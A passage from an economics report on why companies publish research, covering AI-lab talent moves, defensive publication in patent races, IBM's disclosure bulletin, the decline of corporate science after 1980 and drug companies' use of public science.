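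Google DeepMind provides mixed evidence for the talent view. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers on generative AI. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, and Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. But over this period the lab was also turning from open-ended science towards Google's products, while competitors offered cash and shares in companies that had yet to go public. One former engineer complained to Nolan about having to build products after joining a research lab, which is a complaint about the work rather than about publishing. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, neither of which publishes everything.

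The prediction that top scientists will not join a firm unless they can publish has fared poorly in its strictest form. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. Neither lab is completely closed, and both researchers may have negotiated terms that outsiders have not seen. To measure how much such researchers value publishing, an economist would need data like Stern's on several offers to the same researcher, including the pay, shares, computing power and publication rules of each.

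## The rivalry view: publishing to block competitors and steer a field

In the rivalry view, a company publishes because of the effect on its rivals, whereas in the access and talent views, what rivals learn from a paper is a drawback. A paper can stop a competitor from patenting a finding, or it can persuade other researchers to take up the company's problems and methods, but these two aims require quite different papers.

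### How a paper can block a patent

A patent office compares each application with the prior art, which is roughly everything already available to the public. The invention must be new, and it must not be obvious to a skilled person who knows the prior art. A publication adds to the prior art and so makes later patents harder to get. Lawyers use the term "defensive publication" for publishing a finding so that nobody else can patent it.

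The legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky gives an example. Firm A has designed a computer chip 10 per cent faster than the best one available, and firm B has a design that is 5 per cent faster. B's design is too small an advance to earn a patent. But if B publishes it, A's chip may no longer be a large enough advance either.

To show that an invention is not new, an examiner needs a single document that describes all of it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. To show that it is obvious, the examiner can combine several documents if there was some reason to put them together. A firm with half-finished research can therefore help block a rival's patent by publishing only the piece that earlier documents lack. It can publish almost anywhere the public has access, even in its own journal. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, thought this explained why companies routinely publish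 in scientific and technological journals.

### A race for a patent

Suppose a patent requires an advance of 10 steps beyond what is public. Two firms are secretly working along the same line. The leader has made 9 steps and needs 1 more, while the laggard has made 6 and needs 4 more. If the laggard publishes its 6 steps, the total required for a patent rises from 10 to 16. The leader, which already knew everything in the paper, now needs 7 more steps, and the laggard needs 10.

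The laggard is still 3 steps behind, but a 3-step lead matters less in a long race than in a short one. Suppose that one of the two firms makes a step each month, and that each firm is equally likely to make it. Without publication, the laggard wins only if it makes the next 4 steps in a row, and its chance of doing so is about 6 per cent. After publication, it has to make 10 steps before the leader makes 7, and its chance is about 23 per cent.

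A longer race also costs more. In the table, both firms pay for research every month until one of them wins the $100 million patent.

| Situation | Steps needed (leader, laggard) | Laggard's chance | Average length | Laggard's expected gain at $1 million a month | At $2 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 1, 4 | 6% | 1.9 months | +$4.4 million | +$2.5 million |
| Laggard publishes | 7, 10 | 23% | 12.9 months | +$9.8 million | −$3.1 million |
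| Laggard publishes, and the leader learns 2 steps from the paper | 5, 10 | 9% | 9.7 months | −$0.7 million | −$10.4 million |

Publishing more than doubles the lagging firm's expected gain when research is cheap, but leads to a loss when research costs twice as much. Publishing also backfires if the firms have taken slightly different routes and the paper contains steps the leader missed.

Publishing also exposes the laggard to competition from newcomers. Anyone who reads the paper starts with the laggard's 6 steps and needs the same 10 more, so the laggard loses its whole head start over newcomers. If it published only 3 of its steps, the leader would need 4 more and the laggard 7. The laggard would then have a 17 per cent chance of winning and would stay 3 steps ahead of any newcomer.

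Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, analysed a race in which firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. She found that firms with a higher probability of success are more likely to publish, and so are patient firms, which mind less that publishing postpones the prize.

### Where the models differ

In Parchomovsky's model, the firm that is behind publishes so that nobody gets the patent, and both firms then sell the product. He illustrates this with a dice game. Each firm pays $1 to roll a die that shows 1 or 4 with equal chance, and can pay another $1 for a second roll. A patent requires a total at least 6 higher than anything public, so a firm needs two 4s. The patent holder earns $20 and the other firm nothing, but if a publication blocks the patent, each firm earns $8. A firm with a total of 5 cannot get a patent, but it can publish to block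 a rival with 8.

Allowing firms to publish cuts the chance that anyone gets a patent from 44 to 19 per cent. It also raises the two firms' combined research spending from $3 to $3.50, because a firm that has fallen behind now has a reason to continue. If one firm has a better die, with a two-thirds chance of rolling a 4, allowing publication cuts that firm's expected profit by almost a third and raises the weaker firm's from $2.39 to $2.50.

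This result depends on the $8 payoff, which assumes that the weaker firm can make and sell a product it never finished developing and that no third company can use the paper to enter the market. Parchomovsky acknowledged that the real payoff might be much lower.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that laggards would often gain. In their model, publishing pays for a laggard only if:

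v > p(1 − α)x

- v is what the laggard can earn by selling products that the publication has kept free of patents.
- p is its chance of overtaking the leader and winning the patent itself.
- x is the value of the patent if nobody publishes.
- α (alpha) is the share of that value that remains after publication.

Suppose the patent is worth $100 million and publication would reduce its value to $60 million. A laggard with a 10 per cent chance of winning the patent gives up $4 million on average by publishing, and one with a 25 per cent chance gives up $10 million. Publishing is worthwhile only if the laggard can earn more than that in a market where anyone who has read its paper can compete. Lichtman and colleagues thought that most laggards would prefer the small chance of a large prize.

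They found a stronger reason for leaders to publish. Suppose it costs each firm 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100, and the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The leader expects to gain 25 and the laggard 5, so both continue. If the leader publishes some of its results, the patent's value might fall to 70 and the laggard's chance of winning rise to 45 per cent. The laggard's expected winnings are now 31.5, which is less than its costs, so it drops out. The leader is then sure to win, and gains 35 instead of 25. Publishing can also drive out a laggard by revealing how far behind it is.

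The model in Baker and Mezzetti's *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005) is closer to the example of the leader at 9 steps and the laggard at 6. They argue that a firm may publish even when it still wants the patent, because publishing raises the bar for a patent and so lengthens the race. Publication ends the race in Parchomovsky's model, reduces the number of competitors when the leader publishes in Lichtman and colleagues' model, and prolongs the race in Baker and Mezzetti's. Together, the models can give a firm in almost any position a reason to publish. Evidence that companies publish a lot therefore does little to support the models unless it also shows when the companies published and how far along their rivals were.

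### Eisenberg's doubts and the change in American law

The law professor Rebecca Eisenberg replied to Parchomovsky in *The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art* (2000). As Henkel and Pangerl summarise her doubts in *Defensive Publishing* (2008), a competitor's paper may speed up the leader's research or help the leader's lawyers word their patent application to avoid whatever the paper describes. It may also serve as evidence that the invention was not obvious, since a capable competitor had worked on the same problem without solving it.

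She also pointed out that American law protected the leader. At the time, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. Suppose the leader had the complete invention in mind in March and the laggard published in April. If the leader could prove the March date and had kept working diligently, the laggard's paper would not block its patent, but would alert it to apply by the following April.

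Most other countries gave the patent to the first to file. Under that rule, the April paper counts against the leader unless the leader has already applied. Parchomovsky noted that a switch to first-to-file would help firms that publish to block patents, and the United States switched for applications filed from March 2013. A leader can no longer overcome a rival's paper by proving that it had the idea earlier, so one of the main objections to his theory is now much weaker.

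The new American law kept a one-year grace period, which mainly protects inventors from their own disclosures. A leader that publishes its invention can still apply for a patent within a year, and a rival's later paper on the same subject matter does not count against it. The leader therefore has a reason to publish before its rival does. Parchomovsky had proposed this strategy in 2000, though Lichtman and colleagues replied that it would not work under the law of the time. It remains risky for a company that sells abroad, because publishing before filing usually rules out a European patent.

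A firm that is behind in a patent race may profit just by threatening to publish. In Parchomovsky's game, a patent is worth $20 to the leader, but without one the two firms earn only $16 between them. Paying the laggard not to publish therefore saves them $4. If they split the $20 equally, the laggard gets $10. Parchomovsky thought such deals unlikely because the leader could not tell real threats from bluffs, and he cited Arrow's argument about the difficulty of selling information. Lichtman and colleagues answered that the laggard can show the leader its draft paper, since it was going to publish it anyway. They still expected many negotiations to fail, for example because the leader might doubt that the laggard would carry out its threat. When negotiations succeed, no paper appears, so counts of published papers miss these deals.

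### What companies do in practice

Henkel and Pangerl interviewed 56 people about defensive publishing, most of them patent professionals at large German companies. Twenty-six of the 37 companies in the study used it, some for as many as a third of their inventions. But nobody could name a case in which a firm had published to catch up in a patent race, and 26 of the 36 company interviewees who gave an opinion dismissed the idea altogether. Many said that a firm rarely knows how far its competitors have got. Several added that a firm that was behind but had a useful intermediate result would try to patent it instead.

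Companies published mainly to preserve their "freedom to operate", the legal term for being able to use their own inventions without anyone else's permission. Defensive publishing was most attractive when a firm could not tell whether the patent office would grant a patent. Applying might then waste money, and keeping the invention secret might leave the firm paying a rival for something it had invented first. If a patent was certain, the firm could apply for it, and if refusal was certain, the firm could keep the invention secret without worrying that a rival would patent it.

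The same reasoning could justify publishing the $10 million basic research project from the start of this report. The firm keeps $12 million of the project's value if the results stay secret and $8 million if it publishes. Suppose a rival's patent would cost the firm the whole $12 million. Publishing then beats secrecy if the chance of such a patent is more than one in three. That is a high risk for most findings, and a firm facing it would want to consider patenting the finding itself.

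Some companies want to create prior art without anyone noticing. One interviewee suggested a small magazine for Danish farmers, and another recalled a former employer publishing in a journal in the Kyrgyz language. European law counts a document as public if someone could in theory have found it, however unlikely that was. Only two interviewees said their companies published this way. About a third of the companies sometimes used the patent system for the same purpose, for example by filing a cheap national application and then abandoning it.

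IBM ran one of the largest programmes of this kind. From 1958 to 1998 it published the Technical Disclosure Bulletin, which contained short descriptions of inventions and was aimed at the United States Patent Office. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, counted 119 disclosures in 1958, when IBM applied for 378 patents, and 1,143 disclosures and 439 patents in 1967. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM was patenting only about one invention in five.

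Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that IBM did this because of antitrust law. A 1956 settlement with the US government required it to license its patents to anyone who applied, so a patent no longer kept competitors out. IBM still needed to stop others from patenting its inventions and charging it to use them, and publishing a page in the bulletin was a cheap way to do so. After the government filed another case in 1969, the share of inventions that IBM disclosed instead of patenting rose by about 19 percentage points, after adjusting for other changes at the company. As the cases ended, IBM cut back the bulletin and patented more. Its licensing revenue grew from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion by 2000.

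The evidence comes from one company, IBM, and much else changed in computing around 1969. IBM researchers also earned points towards milestones similar to promotions: three for a patent, one for a bulletin entry and none for a scientific paper. Patents took much longer to obtain, so some researchers apparently preferred the bulletin, and part of the growth may reflect employees collecting points.

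Still, the desire for freedom to operate explains the history better than a patent race does. Baker and Mezzetti used data from the bulletin to support their model, but IBM was a leading firm throughout, and its disclosures rose and fell with its legal troubles. The disclosures didn't scare off competitors either, as many firms entered the disk-drive industry while IBM was disclosing heavily. Xerox started a similar programme in 1976, a year after a settlement that required it to license its patents cheaply or for nothing.

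Defensive publication can also involve research close to basic science. In 1994 the drug company Merck worked with Washington University in St. Louis to create a free public database of human gene sequences. Other firms were patenting sequences at the time, and Merck wanted to use them in its own drug research without paying for each one. Each sequence was an input to many possible drugs, so Merck stood to gain more from keeping sequences free than from owning a few. Lichtman and colleagues report that Eisenberg also found some evidence that trailing firms in the race to map the human genome published to block their rivals' patents.

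### Publishing to steer a field

A company may also publish because it wants others to build on its work. Management scholars call this "selective revealing", a concept that Oliver Alexy, Gerard George and Ammon Salter developed in a 2013 article. A firm can reveal a problem, hoping outsiders will solve it, or a solution, hoping they will adopt it. It keeps other knowledge secret, or sells something that becomes more valuable as the solution spreads.

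Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky's *The Value of Giving Away Secrets* (2003) explains how a firm can earn more by patenting less of its invention. Suppose an outside company could spend $10 million on an improvement worth $16 million, but would need a licence to sell it. If the original inventor has a broad patent, it can wait until the improvement exists and then demand half its value. The outsider would be left with $8 million after spending $10 million, so it never starts. If the inventor instead takes a narrow patent that lets it charge only $4 million, and publishes the rest, the outsider makes $2 million and the inventor gets $4 million instead of nothing.

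Steering a field is most useful where people benefit from using the same thing, as with telephones or file formats. A company that sells equipment might publish a technique that runs well on it, hoping that university groups will teach the technique to students who later buy the equipment. Publishing can also keep a rival from patenting the technique. If a rival did patent it, other firms might develop incompatible versions to avoid the patent, so Parchomovsky thought that defensive publication could help common standards emerge.

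AT&T may have used openness to steer semiconductor research. After Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, it held symposia on the technology for American and foreign companies, and after a 1956 antitrust settlement AT&T licensed its patents for free. Ralph Bown, who was in charge of research and patents at Bell Laboratories, wrote in 1954 that sharing new ideas with others would speed up progress, and that the Bell System wanted only the freedom to use the best ideas and would buy or trade for them. AT&T used huge numbers of components, so it had good reason to want other firms to improve them. But it was also under antitrust pressure, so its openness may have owed as much to the government as to any plan to shape the field.

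Companies can also use papers to win over customers. A drug firm with competitors needs to convince doctors that its product works, and a respected journal is more convincing than an advertisement. In a 2012 study of how competition affects drug companies' scientific publications, Francisco Polidoro and Matt Theeke linked the effect to this need to certify products. Certification requires demanding reviewers and readers who trust them, neither of which is necessary when a firm publishes to block competitors.

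### Telling rivalry from access

Publishing to block competitors is fairly easy to distinguish from publishing to gain access to a scientific community. A company that wants access should want the right people to read its papers and know who wrote them. IBM stopped printing researchers' names in the bulletin in 1985, so an outside scientist who read an anonymous entry would not have known whom to call. A company that hides its inventions in a farmers' magazine plainly isn't trying to meet other scientists. But blocking cannot explain why a company would pay its staff to spend months revising a paper to satisfy reviewers and then present it at a conference.

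Changes in patent law could provide a sharper test. If courts decided that nobody could patent a certain kind of finding, companies that had published such findings to block rivals would no longer have a reason to, while companies that published them to stay in touch with outside scientists would continue. The American switch to first-to-file should have made blocking more effective, giving companies more reason to publish for that purpose, and should have mattered much less to those seeking contact with scientists.

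Steering is harder to separate from access, because both require good papers in places where researchers will see them. The clearest difference is the choice of subject. A firm seeking access should publish where it has most to learn, while a firm that wants to steer the field should publish where it is already ahead and has something to sell. It may also release software or data to make its method easier to adopt. Outsiders should then cite the firm more than it cites them. The firm may still not profit from their work, since a widely adopted method may help its competitors just as much.

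Many papers will fit more than one explanation. Henkel and Pangerl found that more companies created prior art through journals, conferences, trade fairs and other outlets with another purpose than through outlets dedicated to defensive publishing. A company's lawyers may approve a paper because it blocks a competitor's patent, while the scientists who wrote it wanted to impress colleagues at a university. To separate these motives, a researcher would need the company's internal records of the results it considered publishing, including those it chose to patent or keep secret.

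## The sceptical view: good science and valuable invention have separated

Sceptics doubt that good science is worth having for a company, an assumption behind the access, talent and rivalry views, which differ only on how a company gains from publishing it. They argue that the research other scientists admire contributes little to a company's inventions. They also point out that after 1980 large American companies published less and less even as they patented more, which suggests that managers had reached the same conclusion.

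### Important papers and important patents

Gittelman and Kogut (2003), in *Does Good Science Lead to Valuable Knowledge?*, studied the papers and patents of 116 American biotechnology firms from 1988 to 1995. Biotechnology should fit the access view well, since many of its firms grew out of university laboratories and their products depend directly on recent biology. Gittelman and Kogut judged a paper's importance by how often later papers cited it, and a patent's by how often later patents cited it.

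Firms that published, collaborated and drew heavily on science tended to do better at patented invention, as the access view predicts. But firms with more important papers tended to have less important patents.

Gittelman and Kogut explained this by arguing that scientists and inventors select ideas in different ways. Scientists cite a paper when it helps them understand something or raises questions they can work on, while later inventors build on a patent when it solves a practical problem. A paper that explains how a family of proteins sends signals between cells might interest hundreds of laboratories without suggesting a product. A patent on a cheaper way to purify one of those proteins might matter to every company that makes it, but not interest most biologists. If a firm's scientists choose projects for their scientific interest, the results will often not solve a practical problem.

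However, Gittelman and Kogut also found that a firm's inventions were more successful when the same people wrote its papers and were named as inventors on its patents, so they did not conclude that firms should keep science and invention apart. Such people know both what is scientifically new and what the firm could use. On this account, a small research firm makes money by combining the two kinds of knowledge, which is harder than being good at either.

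The negative relation has other possible explanations. A firm may let its scientists publish a major discovery because it sees no way to make money from it, and not publish the work that leads to its best patents. Its important papers and patents would then come from different projects, even if excellent science were very useful for invention. Patent citations also measure influence on later patents, which can differ from profit. And 116 firms in one young industry are a narrow basis for a general claim about science.

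### Patents that cite better science are worth more

Poege, Harhoff and colleagues used a far larger sample in *Science quality and the value of inventions* (2019). They matched 4.8 million patented inventions, first filed between 1985 and 2012, with 43 million scientific publications, and found that about 948,000 of the inventions cited at least one of the publications. They rated each paper by how often other papers cited it in its first three years, and each invention by how often American patents cited it in the five years after filing. If an invention cited several papers, they used the highest-rated one.

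Inventions that cited the top tenth of science received 10.2 patent citations on average. Those that cited the bottom tenth received 4.9, slightly fewer than the 5.1 for inventions that cited no science. Inventions linked to science were therefore more valuable only if the science was good. Patents also cited about 40 per cent of papers in the top 1 per cent and 80 per cent of those in the top 0.01 per cent, but almost none of those in the bottom half.

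The gap was smaller for some measures of a patent's monetary value. The rise in listed companies' share prices when the United States granted them patents implied that patents citing the top tenth of science were worth about a third more than those citing the bottom tenth, though share prices may already have reflected much of an invention's value by then. In a survey that asked for the lowest price the owner should have accepted, patents in the top group were worth about three times as much as those in the bottom group, but the two groups together had fewer than 600 patents. Poege and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Jun Suzuki, who found that references to science were associated with higher technological value but slightly lower commercial value.

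None of this proves that better science causes better inventions. An exciting subject may attract both scientists and inventors, so that its papers and patents all collect citations. The result barely changed when inventions were compared within narrower fields of technology, which makes this explanation less likely, although a subject can be fashionable within a narrow field too. Differences between the organisations that applied for the patents accounted for about a third of the relation, presumably because strong organisations both read better papers and make better inventions.

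### How both findings can be true

Gittelman and Kogut asked whether firms that write important papers own important patents, whereas Poege and colleagues asked whether patents that cite important papers are themselves important. The answers can differ because a firm can use a paper it did not write.

Suppose a patent receives 10 citations if it builds on excellent science and 5 if it does not. Firm A writes eight excellent papers, but only two of its ten patents build on excellent science, so its patents average 6 citations. Firm B writes no excellent papers, but it reads those from Firm A and several universities, and six of its ten patents build on them. Its patents average 8 citations. Using excellent science doubles a patent's value in both firms, but the firm that produces the science has less valuable patents on average.

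Poege and colleagues also looked separately at patents whose best cited paper shared an author or an institution with the patent. These patents were worth no more than the others, though they should have been if a firm had to produce excellent science to profit from it. Over part of the range of scientific quality, patents were worth more when the science came from someone else, though not for the very best science.

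The sceptics' broad claim that scientists and inventors value different things therefore looks wrong outside Gittelman and Kogut's sample. Good science was less strongly related to valuable patents in biology than in chemistry or physics, but the relation was still clearly positive. Excellent science is useful, but a firm may not need to produce it itself. This narrower claim still stands, and it is the one that matters to a company deciding whether to run a laboratory.

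Defenders of the access view can reply that firm B still needs people who can recognise an excellent paper. Poege and colleagues found that patents were worth more when they followed soon after the science they cited, especially when that science was excellent. This may favour firms with their own laboratories, but we can't tell from the patents how much research an organisation had to do to move quickly.

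### The rise and fall of the corporate laboratory

American companies did not always believe in doing their own research. In *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi quote T. D. Lockwood of AT&T's patent department, who wrote in 1885 that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors". He thought the department should mainly examine inventions sent in by the public. By the late 1960s AT&T's Bell Laboratories employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Across American manufacturing, the number of scientists and engineers in research grew from under 3,000 in 1921 to nearly 46,000 in 1946.

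Confidence in these laboratories weakened in the 1980s. The best-known disappointment was Xerox, whose research centre in Palo Alto developed the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that Apple and Microsoft later sold. Basic and applied research fell from 28 per cent of American companies' R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015, with the rest going to development. Brookings' *The consequences of cutting corporate R&D budgets* reports that basic research's share of private R&D fell by about half between 1989 and 2007.

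National totals like these could fall simply because new companies that do little research join the count. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) therefore followed individual firms. Their sample contained 4,608 American companies that were listed on the stock market between 1980 and 2006, spent money on R&D and had at least one patent. They found 452,297 scientific articles with an author at one of these companies.

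The average number of papers per publishing firm fell by about 60 per cent over the period, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Much of the fall came from newcomers that published little, but firms already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, when it received more than four times as many patents as in 1992.

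Firms mostly cut back on their best papers. The number they published in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Even drug companies, which published more papers overall, published fewer in the leading journals.

### What investors and buyers paid for science

A fall in output does not show that research had become less valuable to firms, so Arora and colleagues estimated how much of a company's stock market value was associated with its science. They measured each firm's stock of papers, weighting each paper by its citations and reducing its weight by 15 per cent a year. They built a similar measure for patents, then estimated how a firm's market value changed as either stock grew, holding its other assets and R&D spending constant.

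Among firms with established research programmes, a 1 per cent larger stock of papers was initially associated with a market value about 0.06 per cent higher. For the average firm in this group, which had 286 papers and a market value of $4,224 million, that is roughly $900,000 per paper. A decade later the association had fallen to 0.02 per cent, or about $295,000 per paper. The value associated with patents showed no such decline.

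These figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of what a paper is worth. A straight line through them would reach zero about five years later and then turn negative, but nobody believes that good papers began to reduce a company's value. The estimate doesn't mean that publishing a paper adds $900,000 to a company's value, because it also includes the value of what tends to come with a paper, such as skilled staff and promising projects.

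Investors might have misjudged the value of science, so Arora and colleagues also looked at the prices paid in 26,884 acquisitions. Buyers paid more for firms with more papers in the earlier deals, but in the later ones they paid nothing extra for papers, though they paid as much as before for patents. Scientists at firms acquired up to 1996 kept publishing at the same rate after the deal, while those at firms acquired later published about a third less. Only 836 of the acquired firms had ever published a paper, so the evidence on what buyers paid for science comes from a small part of the sample.

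### Did firms do less science or just publish less of it?

Companies might have published fewer papers because research had become less useful to them, because it had become more expensive, or because they had become more secretive. Arora and colleagues used the market values to choose between these explanations. If research becomes more expensive, a firm's existing knowledge should gain value, just as existing houses do when building costs rise. If research becomes less useful to the firm, that knowledge should lose value, and they found that it did.

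They offered several arguments against secrecy as the main cause. A secretive firm should hold back its applied results first, since those are the most useful to competitors, yet the fall in publishing was steepest in leading journals, which mostly carry basic research. A buyer that plans to keep future results secret should still pay for an acquired firm's scientific ability. And national spending figures, which do not depend on what companies publish, show that research spending has fallen relative to development spending.

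The argument about acquisitions is weaker than it looks. A secretive firm's papers are a poor measure of its ability, so if many firms stop publishing, the relation between papers and price will weaken even if buyers value science as much as ever. The stock market estimates have the same problem. Changes in how firms reward their scientists could have a similar effect. From 1989, for example, IBM's scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their internal points from patents.

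The spending figures are harder to dismiss, but they show a fall in research's share of business R&D spending. Arora and colleagues note that, after adjusting for inflation, business spending on research still grew slowly while spending on development grew faster. "Withdrawal from science" therefore fairly describes what many large firms did with their best research, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that American business as a whole was spending less on research each year.

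### Why research may have become less useful to the firm

Science remained as useful for invention as before. The patents in Arora and colleagues' sample came to cite more science over the period, and the papers they cited were about ten years old on average throughout. This agrees with what Poege and colleagues found. It counts against the idea that inventions no longer needed much science, although The Economist suggested in 2007 that companies such as Dell and Apple were succeeding by rearranging existing technology.

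Arora and colleagues found that private and public European companies reduced their publishing at about the same rate from 1997 to 2007. This counts against another popular explanation, that investors' impatience for quarterly profits caused the cuts, because companies without publicly traded shares should then have escaped them. It also counts against explanations based on American laws. It doesn't rule out impatience, since the owners of private companies can be impatient too.

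In the 2015 version of *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora and colleagues favoured two other explanations, that global competition had squeezed profit margins and that companies had narrowed their business. The second follows from Nelson's argument about product lines. In the final article they listed both as possibilities for others to test, and gave more attention to a third, that companies could now buy what they used to make. Competitors' use of a firm's published science may also have harmed the firm more than before, and economists have since tried to measure that harm.

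The supply of inventions for sale grew. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own patents on research the government had paid for. University patent applications rose from about 5,000 in 1995 to more than 20,000 in 2015, and the number of start-ups formed each year around university inventions rose from under 200 to more than 900. In a survey of American companies covering 2007 to 2009, 49 per cent of those that had introduced a new product said their most important new product had come from outside the company.

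As a result, universities did research, start-ups turned it into inventions, and large companies developed and sold the products. Start-ups did not replace the lost corporate science. According to Arora and colleagues, those with venture capital concentrated on patenting and selling discoveries others had made.

### A model of making or buying

Arora and colleagues built a model in which a large firm tries to invent something in its own laboratory and, if it fails, works with a start-up instead. In simplified form, the firm chooses its chance of success in the laboratory as follows:

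p = (V − E) / c

- p is the chance that the firm's own research succeeds.
- V is the value of a successful invention from its own laboratory.
- E is what the firm can expect to earn by turning to a start-up if its own research fails.
- c measures how expensive research is. Reaching a chance p costs ½cp², so each further improvement costs more than the last.

When E is high, failure in the laboratory matters less, so the firm spends less to avoid it. Universities affect both E and c. They train scientists, which makes a laboratory cheaper to run, and produce start-ups, which makes a laboratory less necessary. The table uses hypothetical figures, in millions of dollars, for a firm whose own invention would always be worth 100.

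| Period | c | E | Chance of success in the laboratory | Research spending | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few scientists, few start-ups | 400 | 20 | 20% | 8 | 28 |
| Many scientists, few start-ups | 150 | 25 | 50% | 19 | 44 |
| Many scientists, many start-ups | 140 | 58 | 30% | 6 | 64 |

The laboratory grows and then shrinks, even though science never becomes less useful and research never becomes more expensive. The firm is also better off after cutting its research by two-thirds.

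Society may not benefit when a large firm buys inventions instead of doing its own research. Suppose two start-ups have each found a way to make the same component. A large firm can profit by backing one of them and taking customers from the other, but customers needed only one solution. Had the firm spent the money on its own laboratory, it might have solved a problem that neither start-up was working on. In the model, large firms can therefore buy too much and research too little, even before counting the spillovers that worried Nelson and Arrow. With other figures, they buy too little and research too much, because a firm that must share the profits with a start-up may prefer its own laboratory even when working together would be better for everyone.

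### What this means for the ticket of admission

In the model, E does not depend on how much research the firm does, so a firm that has closed most of its laboratory can choose and develop a start-up's invention just as well as a firm that has kept its laboratory. Rosenberg, and Cohen and Levinthal, would reject this assumption.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on E. With the larger laboratory and its 50 per cent chance of success, the firm would expect to earn about $62 million, slightly less than the $64 million it earns with the smaller one. But if having fewer scientists meant that it sometimes backed the wrong start-up or paid too much, and E fell from $58 million to $40 million, the smaller laboratory would earn only $52 million. The smaller laboratory is the better choice only if E is at least $54 million.

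Therefore, even if Rosenberg is right that research gives a firm access to outside science, the firm may still be right to stop paying for that research. It may get enough of the same knowledge for less money by buying a start-up, licensing a university's patent or hiring a scientist trained elsewhere. But several large companies may bid up the price of the same start-up, and a buyer who cannot judge the science faces Arrow's problem of pricing information before seeing it.

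One of Arora and colleagues' own results suggests that research still helped firms use outside science. Patents from companies that published cited more science over time, while patents from companies that did not publish showed no such trend. Arora and colleagues took this as a sign that absorptive capacity may have become more important even as firms were paying less for it. This evidence is weak because companies in fields close to science are more likely both to publish and to cite papers. The researchers also suggested that large firms might be cutting their research to the minimum they need to use other people's, and warned that a firm that cuts too far may lose that ability permanently.

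The stock market figures end in 2006, which may be too early to show such a loss. They also predate the decade in which AI companies published a lot of research before becoming more secretive.

The minimum depends on what the firm needs to judge. The Pennsylvania Railroad opened a chemical laboratory in Altoona in 1876 to test the steel rails and lubricating oils it bought. The railroad invented little itself but quickly adopted important inventions from outsiders such as George Westinghouse. Testing was enough to judge a rail, but a drug company deciding whether to buy a start-up with one promising molecule may need scientists who could have discovered the molecule themselves.

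## Does taking part in outside science make research more productive? Evidence from drug companies

Drug companies once had little use for scientists who understood disease. The industry did little formal research before the 1930s, according to Cockburn and Henderson's *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001). When Harold Clymer joined the American drug company SmithKline in 1939, his employers told him to treat the job as temporary because they had already hired two people for the laboratory in the previous year and weren't sure the business could justify the cost.

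During the Second World War, more than 20 companies took part in an American government programme to mass-produce penicillin, and afterwards drug firms invested heavily in research. But their main method, random screening, still required little knowledge of biology. Companies collected chemical compounds, including some from swamps, streams and soil, and tested thousands of them in test tubes and animals. To find a drug for high blood pressure, for example, researchers injected compounds into rats or dogs with high blood pressure and checked whether the pressure fell. They usually didn't know why a successful drug worked, and sometimes found a treatment for one disease while looking for a treatment for another.

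Random screening worked well for many years, and firms that relied on it did not need to follow university science closely. The publicly funded Framingham heart study, for example, showed that people with high blood pressure were more likely to develop heart disease and die. This gave companies a reason to look for drugs that lowered blood pressure, but it did not help them find one.

In the 1970s, biologists began to supply that help. By 1972 John Laragh and his collaborators had worked out one of the systems that regulate blood pressure, and by 1975 several companies were using the discovery to design new tests. They could look for a compound that blocked one particular enzyme, rather than for anything that lowered blood pressure in rats. These chemical tests also needed much less of each compound than animal tests did, so firms could test natural substances available only in tiny amounts.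 Genetic engineering later made the tests even more precise by letting firms test compounds against a pure receptor, the molecule a drug acts on. Previously, they might have used ground-up rat brains that probably contained the receptor.

Recent biology had become directly useful to drug companies, and much of it came from universities and government laboratories. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a larger pool of outside knowledge can make a firm's own research more worthwhile, and drug companies' spending fits that prediction. Cockburn and Henderson cite a 1995 estimate by Ward and Dranove that when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, spent 1 per cent more on research, drug companies spent 0.6 to 0.7 per cent more after 6 to 10 years. But the NIH and the companies may have been responding to the same promising discoveries.

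### The histories of 21 drugs

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, economists who worked at Boston University and MIT, asked whether the companies with the closest ties to public science benefited most from it. *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997) combines the histories of 21 drugs, interviews with senior managers and scientists, and a statistical comparison of firms. Two industry experts chose the drugs as having had the greatest effect on medical practice of those introduced between 1965 and 1992.

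Companies developed only five of the 21 drugs, or 24 per cent, with essentially no help from publicly funded researchers. In an earlier study of older drugs, the figure was 38 per cent. Public researchers made the crucial early discovery for all but two of the drugs that came from knowledge of a disease or from fundamental science, but for fewer than half of those that came from random screening. The exact share is unclear because Cockburn and Henderson count five randomly screened drugs in their text but list seven in their table.

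These histories show that companies used public science, but they may not have needed close ties to universities to do so. The discovery behind the ulcer drug Tagamet dates from 1948, and the drug went on sale in 1977. For the antidepressant Prozac, the dates are 1957 and 1987. A company can learn about a 20-year-old discovery from textbooks. Close ties should matter more when firms are racing to use something new. Cockburn and Henderson thought these delays might be getting shorter, but 21 drugs were too few to tell. The experts also chose only successful drugs, so the histories don't show how often university science led companies into expensive failures.

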